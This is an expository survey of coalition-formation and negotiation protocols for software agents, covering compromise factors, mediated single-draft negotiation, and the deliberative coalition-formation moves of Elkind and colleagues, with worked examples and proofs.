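Endriss's protocols search for an offer that everyone accepts. When several coalitions could do a job, the other agents can leave out one that demands too much. In *The Advantages of Compromising in Coalition Formation with Incomplete Information*, Kraus, Shehory and Taase (2004) used simulations to test whether agents facing this risk should ask for less than an equal share.

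In one simulated market, a customer offers payment for jobs made up of several parts, and no agent can do a whole job alone. The agents know who can do which part, but each knows only its own costs exactly. In every round, the agents take turns in random order, either proposing a coalition and a division of the payment or responding to a proposal. The first coalition whose members all agree gets the job, and the payment for unassigned jobs shrinks with every round.

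Suppose a job pays 150, four agents would do it together, and their estimated costs add up to 100. An equal division gives each agent its estimated cost plus 12.5 in profit. An agent with a *compromise factor* of 0.8 asks for only 10 in profit and leaves 2.5 for the others. Kraus and colleagues tested six settings, ranging from 6 agents with two three-part jobs to 16 agents with five four-part jobs, and generated up to 1,500 random cases for each.

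At first, only one agent compromised, while the others insisted on their full equal shares. When agents knew only the average cost of each part, the compromising agent earned the most with a compromise factor of 0.8. When agents knew one another's exact costs, the best factor was 0.9, though 0.8 did about as well. An agent that asked for 2% more than its equal share earned far less than the others.

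Next, all agents used a factor of 0.8. Their average gain rose significantly with incomplete information, but with complete information it did not rise for agents that chose coalitions by expected profit, which was already the better method there. Once everyone used 0.8, an agent gained nothing by switching to any other value that Kraus and colleagues tried. If all agents asked for no profit, they would sign every contract at once, but any agent that then asked for more would profit at the others' expense.

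Kraus and colleagues attribute the benefit of compromising to time pressure, since both the shrinking payments and the race for each job reward early agreement. The rule that members cannot leave a coalition once it has formed also matters. To measure the temptation to leave, they calculated how much one member could demand from another given its alternatives elsewhere. With incomplete information, this averaged 4.34 under equal division and 5.12 when everyone also compromised. A division designed to balance such demands reduced the average to 1.77, but agents earned substantially less with it, partly because it often offered weak agents nothing and they refused to sign. Compromising helps coalitions form quickly, but those coalitions may not last as well where members are free to leave.

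*A Feasible and Practical Coalition Formation Mechanism* builds on these results with a procedure that encourages compromise and can use information about how tasks are related. The procedure works whether agents assign numerical values to tasks or only rank them. In experiments, it significantly reduced the computation and the number of messages agents needed to form coalitions, and using information about related tasks reduced both further. In one application, agents combined linguistic rules to analyse the contents of documents.

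### One draft and a mediator

Gradual concessions work well when the parts of a deal are independent, because each side can give up whatever it values least, but they work less well when the value of one clause depends on another. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) compares this to buying a couch, whose value depends on whether it matches the chair. In the paper's simulations of contracts with such dependencies, ordinary concession reached 94% of the best possible total utility. A simple search for one agent alone came within about 3% of the best result that a more powerful method found, so each agent's own preferences were easy to satisfy. The agents moved straight from their own favourite contracts towards each other's and missed better deals that were not on that path.

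An alternative from human negotiation is for a mediator to write a single draft and revise it based on the parties' reactions. Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated this with two agents and a contract of 100 optional clauses, which allows about 10³⁰ versions. Each agent had a value for each clause and a random value between −1 and 1 for each pair of clauses, which counted only if the contract included both.

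The mediator starts with a random draft. It adds or removes one clause at random, and both agents vote on the result. If both accept, the new version becomes the current draft. Otherwise the mediator goes back to the last draft both accepted and tries another change. This continues for a fixed number of proposals.

Klein and colleagues call agents that accept only improvements *hill-climbers*. These agents get stuck easily. Suppose either of two clauses alone would leave both agents 1 unit worse off, but the two together would leave both 3 units better off. The mediator changes one clause at a time, and since the agents reject each clause on its own, they never get to vote on the pair. They also miss changes that would help one agent a lot and hurt the other very little, because the other votes no. In one typical run, the mediator found only two drafts that improved on the previous one for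 both agents.

*Annealers* are agents that sometimes accept a draft that is worse for them, mostly early on. They accept a loss of L with probability e^(−L/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time. At a temperature of 4, an annealer accepts a loss of 2 about 61% of the time, and at a temperature of 1 about 14% of the time. Eventually it behaves like a hill-climber, but by then it may have passed through worse drafts to reach better ones.

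| Agents | Total utility, as share of the best possible | Agent 1, as share of its own best | Agent 2, as share of its own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| Hill-climber (1) and annealer (2) | 86% | 99% | 51% |
| Two annealers | 98% | 84% | 84% |

A mediator does not improve the outcome by itself. Two hill-climbers did worse than agents making ordinary concessions, although Klein and colleagues' example of ordinary concession had only 40 clauses. Tolerating losses helps a great deal if both agents do it, but each agent is better off as a hill-climber whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Watching the other agent and retaliating does not solve this, because it takes several hundred proposals to tell a hill-climber from an agent that tolerates losses, and the agents settle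 about half of the final total utility within the first hundred.

Klein and colleagues solved this by having the mediator sometimes keep working on a draft that one or both agents rejected, and do so less often as time goes on. The agents themselves can remain hill-climbers. They also mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong yes counts 1, a weak yes 0, a weak no −1 and a strong no −2, and the mediator accepts any draft whose votes add up to at least 0. One agent's strong yes can therefore override the other's weak no. With this information, the agents reached about 99% of the best possible combined utility.

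An agent could exaggerate by marking every vote as strong. Against an honest agent, this raised its result from 84% to 93% of its own best and lowered the honest agent's to 66%. Capping the number of strong votes did not help, because an exaggerator could save them for the end. Counting how often each agent had overridden the other, and never letting either get more than three ahead, did work. An exaggerator then got 78% and its honest opponent 81%, while two honest agents still got 84% each. The exaggerator wastes its overrides on changes it hardly cares about, while the honest agent uses them on changes that matter to it. These results come from simulations, and Klein and colleagues had no proof that honesty is always the best strategy under the rule.

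Each of these runs took 2,500 proposals, partly because the mediator changed clauses at random. Klein and colleagues also tested a version without a mediator, in which the agents take turns proposing changes that benefit them. When the votes go against a change, the agents roll dice to decide whether to keep it anyway, and an agent that overrides the other has to give it one of a small number of tokens. This version also reached 99% of the best possible total, with about 200 exchanges. Programs can easily handle that many, but the households in the cooperative would hardly vote on 200 versions of their work rules. A person or language model mediating for them would need enough information about their preferences to leave out most of the bad drafts.

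## How does the coalition-formation process of Elkind and colleagues work?

In *United for Change*, agents can consider many proposals at once, each backed by a coalition, whereas the mediator of Klein and colleagues works on a single draft and has two agents vote on every version. Agents switch coalitions, coalitions join forces around new proposals, and the process ends when nobody has a permitted move left. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022), in *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation*, give the example of a country where one party has long held power, partly by undemocratic means. The opposition parties disagree about a lot, but they may eventually care more about a common platform that could defeat the government than about their differences.

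Agents in the model want to support a winning proposal. An agent never joins a coalition whose proposal she does not approve, and among coalitions whose proposals she does approve, she prefers the larger one. The distance between a proposal and her ideal point affects only whether she approves it. She will therefore leave a small coalition around her ideal point for a larger one whose proposal is only slightly better for her than the status quo.

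Each agent therefore only has to say whether she prefers a given proposal to what the group has now. She answers truthfully, an assumption that is open to doubt when agents can gain by lying. She is also short-sighted, judging a move by the coalition it puts her in without trying to predict what others will do afterwards.

At the start, every agent supports some proposal she approves, often as its only supporter. An agent may support the status quo only if she approves nothing else, and such agents never move. *United for Change* acknowledges that this assumption may be too strong. In a real group, some members would probably support the status quo at first because they had not heard of anything better, and would switch only after seeing a coalition around a proposal they liked.

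### When the process counts as a success

A coalition structure is *terminal* if no permitted move leads out of it. The same structure can be terminal when agents may move only one at a time but not when whole coalitions may move.

Let m be the highest support that any proposal other than r has. A coalition structure is *successful* if it contains a coalition of m agents around a proposal with support m, which means that everyone who approves the proposal is in that coalition. The process is successful if it ends in such a structure. If seven agents approve the most-supported proposal but only six of them are in its coalition, the structure is not successful, even though the group has found the right proposal.

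The process succeeds when as many agents as possible support one proposal they all approve. If the most widely approved proposal has the approval of four agents out of ten, gathering those four is a success. If a majority approves some proposal, a successful process ends with a majority supporting one proposal. That proposal would also win, or tie for first place, in an election in which every agent marked every proposal she approves. In the process, however, each agent supports one proposal at a time and never has to consider most of the others.

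The rules also don't set an order, so when several moves are available, the agents can make any of them. If a theorem guarantees success for a certain kind of move, it does so for every order in which the agents might make those moves.

Economists study similar questions as *hedonic games*, in which agents care about who is in their group, and a grouping is stable if nobody wants to leave it. Here, each coalition also forms around a proposal, so an agent may be glad to join four people in supporting one proposal but refuse to join the same four in supporting another.

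### One agent at a time

The simplest move is a *deviation*, in which one agent leaves her coalition for another that is at least as large and whose proposal she approves. Once she joins, that coalition is larger than her old one was.

An example from *United for Change* shows how easily deviations get stuck, even when all proposals lie on a line. The status quo is at 0, and the proposals are a at 1, b at 5 and c at −1. Three agents have their ideal point at a, four at b and three at c, and each group forms a coalition around the proposal at its ideal point.

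The four agents at 5 approve a, since it is 4 away from them and the status quo is 5 away. Together with the three agents at 1, that makes seven out of ten who approve a. Yet nobody can move. The agents at 1 do not approve b, because it is 4 away from them and the status quo is only 1 away. The coalition for a has three members, so the first agent at 5 to join it would be in a coalition of four, which is the size of the one she is already in. All four could form a coalition of seven by moving together, but agents deviate one at a time. Additional proposals would not help either, because an agent moving alone can only join an existing coalition.

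Without the size condition, the agents at 5 would no longer be stuck, but an agent who approves the proposals of two coalitions could go back and forth between them forever.

### Moving as a coalition

In a *follow* move, a whole coalition joins another and adopts its proposal, which all the joining members must approve. On the line, the four agents at 5 can follow the three at 1. The resulting coalition of seven is successful, because agents on opposite sides of 0 never approve the same proposal.

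Here the larger coalition joins the smaller one. If the smaller coalition always had to join the larger, all ten agents would stay where they were, since the three at 1 still don't approve b.

The next example shows how following fails in the plane. The status quo is at (0, 0), and the example begins with agents 1 to 4 in the table. Agents 1 and 2 form a coalition around a = (−3, 3), and agents 3 and 4 form one around b = (3, 3). The table's other two agents and the proposal q come in later.

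| Agent | Ideal point | Distance to r | to a (−3, 3) | to b (3, 3) | to p (0, 3) | to q (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, 3) | 4.24 | 0 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 6.08 | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 6.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.12 |
| 4 | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 6.08 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 4.47 |
| 5 | (−4, 0) | 4.00 | 3.16 | 7.62 | 5.00 | 3.61 |
| 6 | (4, 0) | 4.00 | 7.62 | 3.16 | 5.00 | 5.39 |

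Neither side approves the other's proposal, so nobody can deviate or follow. All four agents approve p = (0, 3), but no coalition supports it yet. A *merge* lets two coalitions unite around any proposal that all their members approve, including a new one.

Merges would also get the housing cooperative to its compromise. Starting from their separate drafts, Ana and Ben can merge around four and a half hours each of gardening and repairs, and then merge with Chloe around (3, 3, 3). Ana and Ben like the second proposal less, but they agree to it because it makes their coalition larger. In the version that Briman, Shapiro and Talmon use, the process stops as soon as one coalition reaches a chosen share of the agents. If that share is a simple majority, the process stops after Ana and Ben merge, before Chloe can join them.

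### Why these moves come to an end

With deviations alone, the process ends after at most n² moves, where n is the number of agents. The proof tracks the sum of the squared coalition sizes, which is 3² + 4² + 3² = 34 for the ten agents on the line.

Suppose an agent moves from a coalition of x members to one of y members, where y is at least x. The sum changes by

(y + 1)² + (x − 1)² − y² − x² = 2(y − x) + 2,

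which is at least 2. So every deviation raises the sum. But the sum can never exceed n², its value when all the agents are in a single coalition, so the agents must run out of deviations within n² moves.

The bound is loose, because the sum is never below n, its value when every agent is alone, and each deviation raises it by at least 2. There can therefore be at most n(n − 1)/2 deviations, or 45 for ten agents.

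The argument also covers follow moves and merges. When coalitions of x and y members become one, the sum rises by 2xy, because (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy. On the line, the follow move raises the sum from 34 to 58. The same limit therefore holds for any mixture of deviations, follow moves and merges. If coalitions only move as a whole, the process takes at most n − 1 moves, because each move reduces the number of coalitions by one.

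### Leaving dissenters behind

Now agent 5, at (−4, 0), joins the coalition around a, and agent 6, at (4, 0), joins the one around b. Each approves her coalition's proposal because it is 3.16 away from her, while the status quo is 4 away. But p is 5 away from both agents, so they reject it and the merge around p fails.

No other point in the plane would make the merge possible, because the ideal points of agents 5 and 6 lie in exactly opposite directions from r and no proposal can satisfy both. These two agents, one on each side, are enough to keep the other four apart.

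A *compromise* avoids this by letting coalitions split. All agents in two coalitions who approve a proposal p form a new coalition around it, and the others keep their old proposals. The new coalition must be larger than each of the two old ones. In the example, agents 1 to 4 form a four-member coalition around p, larger than the old coalitions of three, and agents 5 and 6 are left alone with a and b.

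If r, a, b and p are the only possible proposals, as they are in *United for Change*, this outcome is successful, because no proposal has more than four supporters. If agents may propose any point in the plane, the outcome is not even terminal, because everyone except agent 6 approves q = (−1, 2), so the coalition of four can merge with agent 5 around it. The process then ends with five agents together. Agent 3 only slightly prefers q to the status quo, since q is 4.12 away from her ideal point and the status quo is 4.24 away. But under the model's rules she is better off than she was with p, because she has one more ally.

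In another example from *United for Change*, a compromise creates a majority coalition where none existed. Seven agents and four proposals lie on a circle with the status quo at its centre. An agent approves a proposal exactly when the two are less than 60 degrees apart, because at 60 degrees the proposal is as far from her as the status quo is. The proposals a and b lie 60 degrees to either side of p, and c lies opposite p. Three agents support a, three support b, and one supports c. In each coalition of three, two members lie between their current proposal and p, while the third lies on the other side of their proposal, too far from p to approve it. No coalitions can merge, because each has a member who approves only its current proposal. However, four of the seven agents approve p, so they can compromise by forming a new coalition around it, which leaves each of the other three in a coalition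 of one.

We can no longer use the sum of squares to show that the process ends, because a compromise doesn't always increase it. When the six agents in the plane split around p, the sum is 3² + 3² = 18 before the move and 4² + 1² + 1² = 18 after it. The sum can even fall, as it does from 50 to 44 when two coalitions of five become one of six and two of two. Sequences of compromises still always end, but they can be far longer than n².

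A special case, the *subsume* move, stays within the old limit. In this move, one coalition joins the new proposal as a whole and only the other splits. If the first has y members, and x members of the second join them while z stay behind, the sum changes by 2x(y − z). The new coalition, with x + y members, must be larger than the one that split, which had x + z, so y is greater than z and the sum rises. The six agents could have made such a move at the outset, because agents 1, 2 and 5 all approve q, and agents 3 and 4 could have joined them there, leaving only agent 6 behind.

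### More than two coalitions

Two coalitions are sometimes too few. *United for Change* gives an example with three yes-or-no clauses, none of them in force. The first agent wants only clause 1 and is alone in a coalition around it. The second agent wants only clause 2 and is in a coalition around it with the third, who wants clauses 1 and 2. The fourth agent wants only clause 3 and is in a coalition around it with the fifth, who wants clauses 1 and 3.

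The first, third and fifth agents all approve a text that contains only clause 1, and no text has more supporters. But if the third agent joins the first, they form a coalition of two, which is no larger than the one she is already in. The same is true if the fifth agent joins the first, or if the third and fifth agents leave together without the first. To form a larger coalition, all three must move at once, and they belong to three different coalitions.

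A *k-compromise* makes this possible. Agents from at most k coalitions form a new coalition around a proposal. As before, everyone in those coalitions who approves the proposal joins, the rest stay behind, and the new coalition must be larger than each of the old ones. An ordinary compromise is a 2-compromise, and the five agents need a 3-compromise.

| Move | Who joins the new coalition | Its proposal | Condition on size | Example that needs it |
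|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | one agent and the coalition she joins | the one that coalition has | joined coalition at least as large as her old one | |
| Follow | two whole coalitions | one that either of them has | none | ten agents on the line |
| Merge | two whole coalitions | any that all members approve | none | four agents in the plane |
| Subsume | one whole coalition, part of another | any that all who join approve | larger than the coalition that splits | |
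| Compromise | approvers from two coalitions | any | larger than both old coalitions | six agents in the plane, if q is unavailable |
| k-compromise | approvers from up to k coalitions | any | larger than each old coalition | five agents and three clauses |

Whenever a deviation, a follow move or a merge is possible, some compromise is possible too. A structure that is terminal for compromises is therefore also terminal for these weaker moves. The hierarchy measures how much negotiating skill a group needs. *United for Change* makes no claim about how often real groups make each kind of move.

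If k is as large as the number of coalitions, the process succeeds in one step, in which everyone who approves a most-supported proposal gathers around it. This is hardly a process, because the whole group has to coordinate at once. How small k can be while the process still succeeds depends on the space of proposals.

### Where the new proposal comes from

Deviations and follow moves use proposals that already have a coalition. The other moves, starting with the merge, may need a new proposal, and the definitions don't specify how to find one. *United for Change* suggests that a member of one of the coalitions or an outside mediator could put it forward, and mentions a bot for platforms such as LiquidFeedback and Polis as future work. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon describe the original model as relying on an oracle, an outside source that supplies the compromise.

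Because of this gap, a real group may stop before it reaches a terminal state. The model's process ends when no permitted move exists, but a real group stops when nobody can think of one, and its members may be unable to tell the two situations apart. If nobody had come up with (−1, 2), the six agents in the plane would have stopped with a coalition of four around p and had no way of knowing that a coalition of five was possible. Finding that point takes a rough idea of where five agents stand, which is much more than any of them needs to vote on it.

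Whoever writes the draft can also choose between proposals that count as equally good in the model because the same agents approve them. For example, the five agents who approve (−1, 2) would also approve (−0.5, 1), which is slightly closer to agent 3 (at a distance of 4.03 instead of 4.12) but much further from agent 1 (3.20 instead of 2.24).

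## When does the process find the most-supported proposal?

The number of coalitions that must deal with one another at once to find the most-supported proposal depends on which proposals exist and how agents measure distance. On a line, letting one coalition follow another is enough. In ordinary space, with every point available as a proposal, compromises between two coalitions are enough. Such compromises may not be enough when the group decides on a bundle of yes-or-no clauses.

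Because every sequence of moves ends, the proofs only need to show that every terminal structure is successful. Let m be the highest support of any proposal. All members of a coalition approve its proposal, so a coalition of m agents would already be a success, and every coalition in an unsuccessful structure must have fewer than m members. If the m approvers of a most-supported proposal joined together, their coalition would therefore be larger than any they belong to now. They can be stopped from doing so only if they are spread over more coalitions than can deal at once.

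### Lines and trees

Suppose the status quo is at 0 on a line, and two coalitions have formed around proposals to its right, at 3 and 8. An agent approves the proposals between 0 and twice her ideal point, so every member of the coalition around 8 has an ideal point above 4. They all therefore approve 3 too, and their coalition can follow the other one. In general, the coalition farther out approves the nearer proposal on its side. When no follow moves remain, each side has at most one coalition, which contains every agent who approves anything on that side. The larger of the two is successful.

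This works for any set of proposals on the line, even a small one, because a coalition that follows another adopts a proposal already in the set.

A tree is a space in which proposals branch out from the status quo. Suppose the housing cooperative has no energy plan. "Solar panels" is one step away from that, "panels on the roof" is two, and "panels on the roof, paid for with a loan" is three. Another branch leads from "solar panels" to "panels on the garage" and then to "panels on the garage, paid for from savings". A household at the end of the roof branch is three steps from the status quo and four from the end of the garage branch, so it rejects the plan there, and vice versa. Neither household can follow the other, but they can merge around plain "solar panels", which both approve because it is only two steps from each.

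*United for Change* proves that merges always succeed on a tree. One way to see this is to compare the route from r to an agent with the route from r to a proposal p. If they share a first stretch of length s, the distance between the agent and p is the sum of the two routes' lengths minus 2s. She is therefore closer to p than to r exactly when s is more than half the length of the route to p. So the approvers of p are the agents in the part of the tree beyond the midpoint between r and p. For any two such parts, either they don't overlap or one contains the other.

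Take a most-supported proposal q and all the coalitions that include at least one of its approvers. The approvers of each coalition's proposal overlap with those of q, so one group must contain the other. Since no proposal has more approvers than q, q's approvers include all of the other proposal's approvers. Every member of these coalitions therefore approves q. If there are two or more such coalitions, they can merge around q, and if there is only one, it already contains all m of q's approvers.

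Both guarantees also hold for groups that can make compromises.

### Every point in space

Merges can fail in Euclidean space, as in the example with six agents in the plane. But *United for Change* proves that compromises between two coalitions always succeed there, in any number of dimensions, if every point is available as a proposal.

The argument is easiest to follow in the plane. Suppose there are at least three coalitions. Let C be a largest one, with proposal p, and draw the line through r perpendicular to the direction of p. Everyone who approves p lies strictly on p's side of this line, so all of C does. There are three possibilities for the agents outside C.

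1. At least one of them also lies strictly on p's side. She and all of C then approve any proposal that lies in the direction of p and close enough to r. She can join C around such a proposal, and the new coalition is larger than any existing one.
2. None lies strictly on p's side, but at least one is exactly on the line. Turning the line by a tiny angle brings her over to p's side without losing anyone from C, and she can join as before.
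3. All of them lie strictly on the other side. Any two of the remaining coalitions can then merge around a proposal a short way from r in the direction opposite to p.

So a structure with three or more coalitions is never terminal. If there are only two coalitions and the structure is unsuccessful, all m approvers of a most-supported proposal belong to those two, so the two coalitions can compromise around it. If there is only one coalition, it contains everyone and is successful. In higher dimensions, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

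In the next example, agents 1 to 3 form a coalition around (0, 1), and agents 4 and 5 are each alone with their ideal points.

| Agent | Ideal point | Distance to r | to (0, 1) | to (0, −1) | to (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 2) | 2.24 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 2.12 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 4 | (3, −1) | 3.16 | 3.61 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
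| 5 | (−3, −1) | 3.16 | 3.61 | 3.00 | 3.81 |

Agents 4 and 5 both lie below the horizontal line through r, so they can merge around (0, −1), leaving a coalition of three and a coalition of two. No line through r has all five agents strictly on one side, so no proposal has five approvers, but (0.5, 0.5) has four. Agent 4 now leaves agent 5 and joins the other three around (0.5, 0.5). She could have done this at the start, but the theorem guarantees that such detours never keep the process from finding the most-supported proposal.

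The proof works even if some points in space are unavailable as proposals, as long as the group can make every sufficiently small change to the status quo, r. This is because an agent who approves a proposal also approves every point on the straight line between it and r, so all the proposals in the argument can be as close to r as we like.

### Yes-or-no clauses

A bundle of yes-or-no clauses doesn't allow small changes, because the smallest possible change is a whole clause. The five agents from the previous section, who needed a 3-compromise, show what can go wrong. Agent 1 is alone with clause 1, agents 2 and 3 are in a coalition around clause 2, and agents 4 and 5 are in one around clause 3. Agents 3 and 5 also want clause 1. There are only seven possible texts besides the status quo, in which no clause is in force.

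| Clauses in the text | Approved by agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | none |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 and 5 |

Only the text with clause 1 alone has the three approvers that a larger coalition needs, and they belong to three different coalitions.

If each agent starts alone with her own ideal text, the group can reach this position in only two moves, when agent 3 joins agent 2 and agent 5 joins agent 4. If agent 3 or agent 5 joins agent 1 instead, the process succeeds. So with yes-or-no clauses, success can depend on who happens to talk to whom first.

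The clauses can also be read as coordinates in three-dimensional space, with agent 1 at (1, 0, 0), agent 3 at (1, 1, 0) and so on. The number of clauses on which two texts differ is then the squared Euclidean distance between them, because each differing clause adds 1. Squaring does not change which of two points is closer, so every agent approves the same texts under either measure. The example therefore shows that the process can also fail in Euclidean space when only the eight corners of a cube are available.

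If the group can adopt clauses in part, the difficulty disappears. The point (½, ½, ½) is about 0.87 from every agent, while the status quo is 1 away from agents 1, 2 and 4 and about 1.41 away from the other two, so all five approve the point. Adding this proposal therefore raises the highest support from three agents to five.

The outcome also depends on how agents measure distance. Suppose they add up the differences clause by clause, so that (½, ½, ½) is 1.5 away from agent 1. She now rejects it, because the status quo is only 1 away. Under this measure, an agent approves a text if the clauses she wants have more total weight in it than the clauses she does not want. Agents 1, 2 and 4 each want a different single clause, so no two of them can approve the same text. Agent 3, who wants clauses 1 and 2, can never agree with agent 4, who wants only clause 3. Agents 2 and 5 can never agree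 for the same reason. Whichever two coalitions deal with each other, at most two of their members approve the same text, so the process remains stuck even though every point in the space is available.

The guarantee for Euclidean space thus depends partly on the fact that adding a small amount of something unwanted increases straight-line distance very little. If a text contains a share t of every clause, agent 1's squared distance from it is (1 − t)² + 2t², or 1 − 2t + 3t². For small t, her gain on her own clause outweighs her loss on the other two. When distance is the sum of the differences on each clause, hers is 1 + t, so any positive t leaves her worse off.

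### How many coalitions have to deal at once

With yes-or-no clauses, a group that wants a guarantee of finding the most-supported proposal must allow compromises among more than two coalitions. *United for Change* proves that with d clauses, a compromise among at least d coalitions may be needed. The five-agent example extends to any number of clauses. Suppose one agent wants only clause 1, and each other clause has a coalition of d − 1 agents. Each member of such a coalition wants only its clause, except for one who also wants clause 1. The text with clause 1 alone then has d approvers, one in each of d coalitions. Together they outnumber every existing coalition by at least one, but if any of them is missing, the rest do not outnumber a coalition that some of them would have to leave. Three clauses give the original example, and ten require 82 agents.

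The exact requirement is 3 coalitions for three clauses, but 5 coalitions for four clauses. An example with 25 agents shows how the requirement can exceed the number of clauses.

| Text of the coalition | Members | What they want | Members who approve clause 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| clause 1 | 1 | clause 1 | 1 |
| clause 2 | 4 | three want clause 2, one wants 1 and 2 | 1 |
| clause 3 | 4 | three want clause 3, one wants 1 and 3 | 1 |
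| clause 4 | 4 | three want clause 4, one wants 1 and 4 | 1 |
| clauses 2, 3 and 4 | 12 | four for each pair of these clauses, three of whom also want clause 1 | 9 |

Clause 1 alone has 13 approvers, one more than the largest coalition has members. Without that coalition of twelve, only four approvers remain, which is no more than the size of the coalitions around single clauses. Without any one of the other coalitions, twelve remain, which is no more than the size of the largest coalition. No other text has more than twelve approvers in the whole group, and none has enough approvers within a smaller set of coalitions for them to compromise on it.

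In the other direction, *United for Change* proves that 2^(d−1) + (d + 1)/2 coalitions are always enough, which is 6 for three clauses and, rounded down, 10 for four. A parity argument lowers this bound slightly, to 2^(d−1), which is the number of texts with an odd number of clauses. An agent approves a text exactly if she wants more than half of its clauses. If the text has four clauses, she must want at least three, so she would still approve it with any one clause removed. The same holds for any text with an even number of clauses, so everyone in a coalition around an even text also approves an odd one. Two coalitions that both approve the same odd text can merge around it. Once no merges are left, there is at most one coalition for each odd text. So 4 coalitions are enough for three clauses and 8 for four, still somewhat more than the exact numbers.

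The gap between d and 2^(d−1) was wide. In their later paper on complexity, Elkind and colleagues showed that the requirement can grow exponentially, which puts it towards the upper end. Their construction uses coalitions of very unequal size. Suppose three coalitions have 810, 90 and 10 members, and nine tenths of each approve a text with one extra clause that no coalition has adopted. That makes 729, 81 and 9 approvers. The approvers in the two largest coalitions total 810, which is no larger than the largest coalition. Those in the two smallest total 90, which is no larger than the coalition of 90. Only the approvers from all three together, who number 819, can form a larger coalition.

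The pattern works for any number of coalitions, as long as there are enough different texts for each to have its own. Elkind and colleagues set one clause aside as the extra one and divide the others into blocks of nine. Each coalition's text consists of a different selection of a third of the blocks. Each member wants barely more than half the clauses in their own coalition's text and none outside it, except that some also want the extra clause. They therefore approve that text and reject every other coalition's. With 136 clauses, there are 15 blocks and 3,003 ways to choose five of them, and a successful process may need a compromise among at least 3,002 coalitions. In general, with d clauses, for suitable d, it may need a compromise among at least 3^((d−1)/27) − 1 coalitions.

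Most of the proof rules out other texts that would let a few coalitions advance more easily. To do that, Elkind and colleagues make the share of members who approve the extra clause extremely close to 1, which requires each coalition to be a tiny fraction of the size of the next larger one. With 136 clauses, the number of agents in the largest coalition would have more than 34,000 digits.

No real group comes near this, and a simple count gives a much lower limit for groups of ordinary size. Suppose a compromise requires k coalitions and no compromise among fewer is possible. Each of the k contributes at least one approver. Take the j smallest, with j less than k. They contain at least j approvers, who cannot form a coalition larger than all of these j, because that would be a compromise among fewer than k. The largest of the j must therefore have at least j members. So in order of size,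 the first k − 1 coalitions have at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k − 1 members, and the largest of all has at least k − 1 too. Three coalitions require at least 1 + 2 + 2 agents, so the example with five agents is the smallest possible. Fourteen require at least 104, so a group of 100 agents never needs more than 13 coalitions to deal at once, however many clauses it votes on and whatever the space of proposals looks like. Coordinating 13 coalitions would still be difficult, especially if nobody knows in advance which 13 are needed.

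### Budgets, texts and committees

Many kinds of decision fit this geometry. *Aggregation over Metric Spaces* (Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues, 2021) treats elections, budgets and legislation as voting in a suitable space with distances. Choosing a committee of any size, for instance, means deciding yes or no on each candidate, with nothing in between, so the failures above can occur.

Some yes-or-no questions have intermediate options that the ballot leaves out. A cooperative voting on whether to allow pets, subletting and barbecues could allow pets only on the ground floor, subletting for one month a year and barbecues on Sundays. If members mind small concessions as little as straight-line distance implies, offering these partial versions helps the process more than adding another coalition.

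Even if a group can move budget funds in cents, the Euclidean guarantee does not hold for a member who objects equally to every euro spent on the wrong item, because she is adding up differences. Her view of the first few euros spent on an unwanted project matters more here than how finely the budget can be divided.

Texts are harder to classify. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon convert them into vectors, so that a blend of two drafts becomes a point between them, and the resulting space looks like one where pairs of coalitions are enough. They recover the convergence results of the original model for a version in which agents vote predictably, move only to larger coalitions they strictly prefer, and leave a coalition only if every member approves. But a coalition that needs unanimity can only move as a whole, which amounts to a merge, and merges can get stuck in the plane. The process is still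 guaranteed to end, but no longer guaranteed to end with the most-supported proposal.

Their mediator also places each compromise at the average of the two coalitions' proposals, weighted by size. In the example with five agents in the plane, the coalition of three is around (0, 1) and the coalition of two around (0, −1), so the mediator would suggest (0, 0.2). Only the original three approve that point, and agent 4 stays where she is. The theorem guarantees that a point like (0.5, 0.5) exists, but averaging doesn't find it. (With a simple majority as the goal, the process would have stopped earlier, at three agents out of five.)

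### If opinions move as well

*Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation* (Ben Zvi, Leizerovich and Talmon, 2021) studies a different process, in which discussion changes what the agents want. In each round, a voting rule picks a winner based on the agents' current ideal points, and every ideal point then moves a fixed small distance towards the winner. The process succeeds if all agents end up at the same point.

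The process always finds the most-supported proposal if the rule picks the point with the smallest total distance to the agents. When an agent moves towards the winner, she gets closer to it by at least as much as she gets closer to any other point, so the winner stays the same and every agent eventually reaches it. One such rule is the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. Ben Zvi and colleagues prove the same for several other ranking rules. In spaces with real coordinates, they also prove it for the average and the median of each coordinate, whether distance is measured in a straight line or as the sum of the differences in each coordinate.

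The process also succeeds here when proposals consist of yes-or-no clauses. Among the five agents who got stuck, a majority wants clause 1 and majorities reject clauses 2 and 3, so the majority winner is the text with clause 1 alone. If every agent changes her mind about one clause per round, all five agree on that text after two rounds. But this success follows largely from the assumption that every agent always moves towards the winner, which Ben Zvi and colleagues call very extreme. They regard the failures as the stronger results because even agents this willing to compromise do not always reach consensus.

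The process can fail when distance counts only the largest difference in any coordinate. Suppose three agents start at (−4, 2, 2), (2, −4, 2) and (2, 2, −4). Their average is (0, 0, 0), at distance 4 from each. If the first agent moves to (−3, 3, 3), she is only 3 away from the average, because the increases in her other two coordinates do not count. If the others do the same, the new average is (1, 1, 1), and each agent is again at distance 4 from it. They can repeat this forever without getting closer to one another. They could instead move straight to the average and meet there, but this measure does not require them to.

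The status quo has no special role in this process. Suppose none of three clauses is in force, and each of three agents wants a different one. A majority rejects each clause, so the text without any of them wins, and after one round all three agents prefer the status quo.

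## How hard is it to compute a compromise, and how many steps can the process take?

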